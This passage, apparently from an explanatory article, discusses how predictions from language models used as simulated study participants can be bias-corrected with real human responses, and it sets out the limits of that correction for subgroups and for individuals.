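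The gains so far have been modest. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman (2025) writes that the few demonstrations with data from human studies increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%, even when simulated answers far outnumbered real ones. By the formula above, a 15% increase corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. She points out that people's responses in psychology experiments are often noisy, which limits how well any model can predict them.

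Adding more simulated answers without correcting them hardly reduced the error in Verasight's test. In *Study planning is better served by Monte Carlo simulation than AI-generated participants*, Cummins (2026) recommends that researchers planning a study write down a range of plausible effects and variances and calculate how many participants each would require, rather than use simulated participants to estimate the likely effect.

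The correction also works for experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes randomised trials in which researchers have predictions for every participant but measure the real outcome for only some of them. With a suitable design, the estimate of the average treatment effect remains unbiased, and good predictions make it more precise. Researchers can save money if predictions cost much less than measurements, but they still need human participants.

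A correction for the whole population may be wrong for groups within it. In the example, the model could be 15 points too high for renters and 5 points too low for homeowners. If the two groups are equally large, the average error is still 5 points, and subtracting it from everyone's prediction would make the homeowners' estimate worse. Hullman warns about errors of this kind, which can distort a result even when the model's average error is small. Researchers can correct each group separately, but they need enough real respondents from each.

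The correction also doesn't provide any knowledge of individuals. Lowering every predicted probability by 5 points leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so a model that couldn't distinguish supporters from opponents still can't. To correct the prediction for one person, researchers would have to ask that person the question, which would make the prediction unnecessary.
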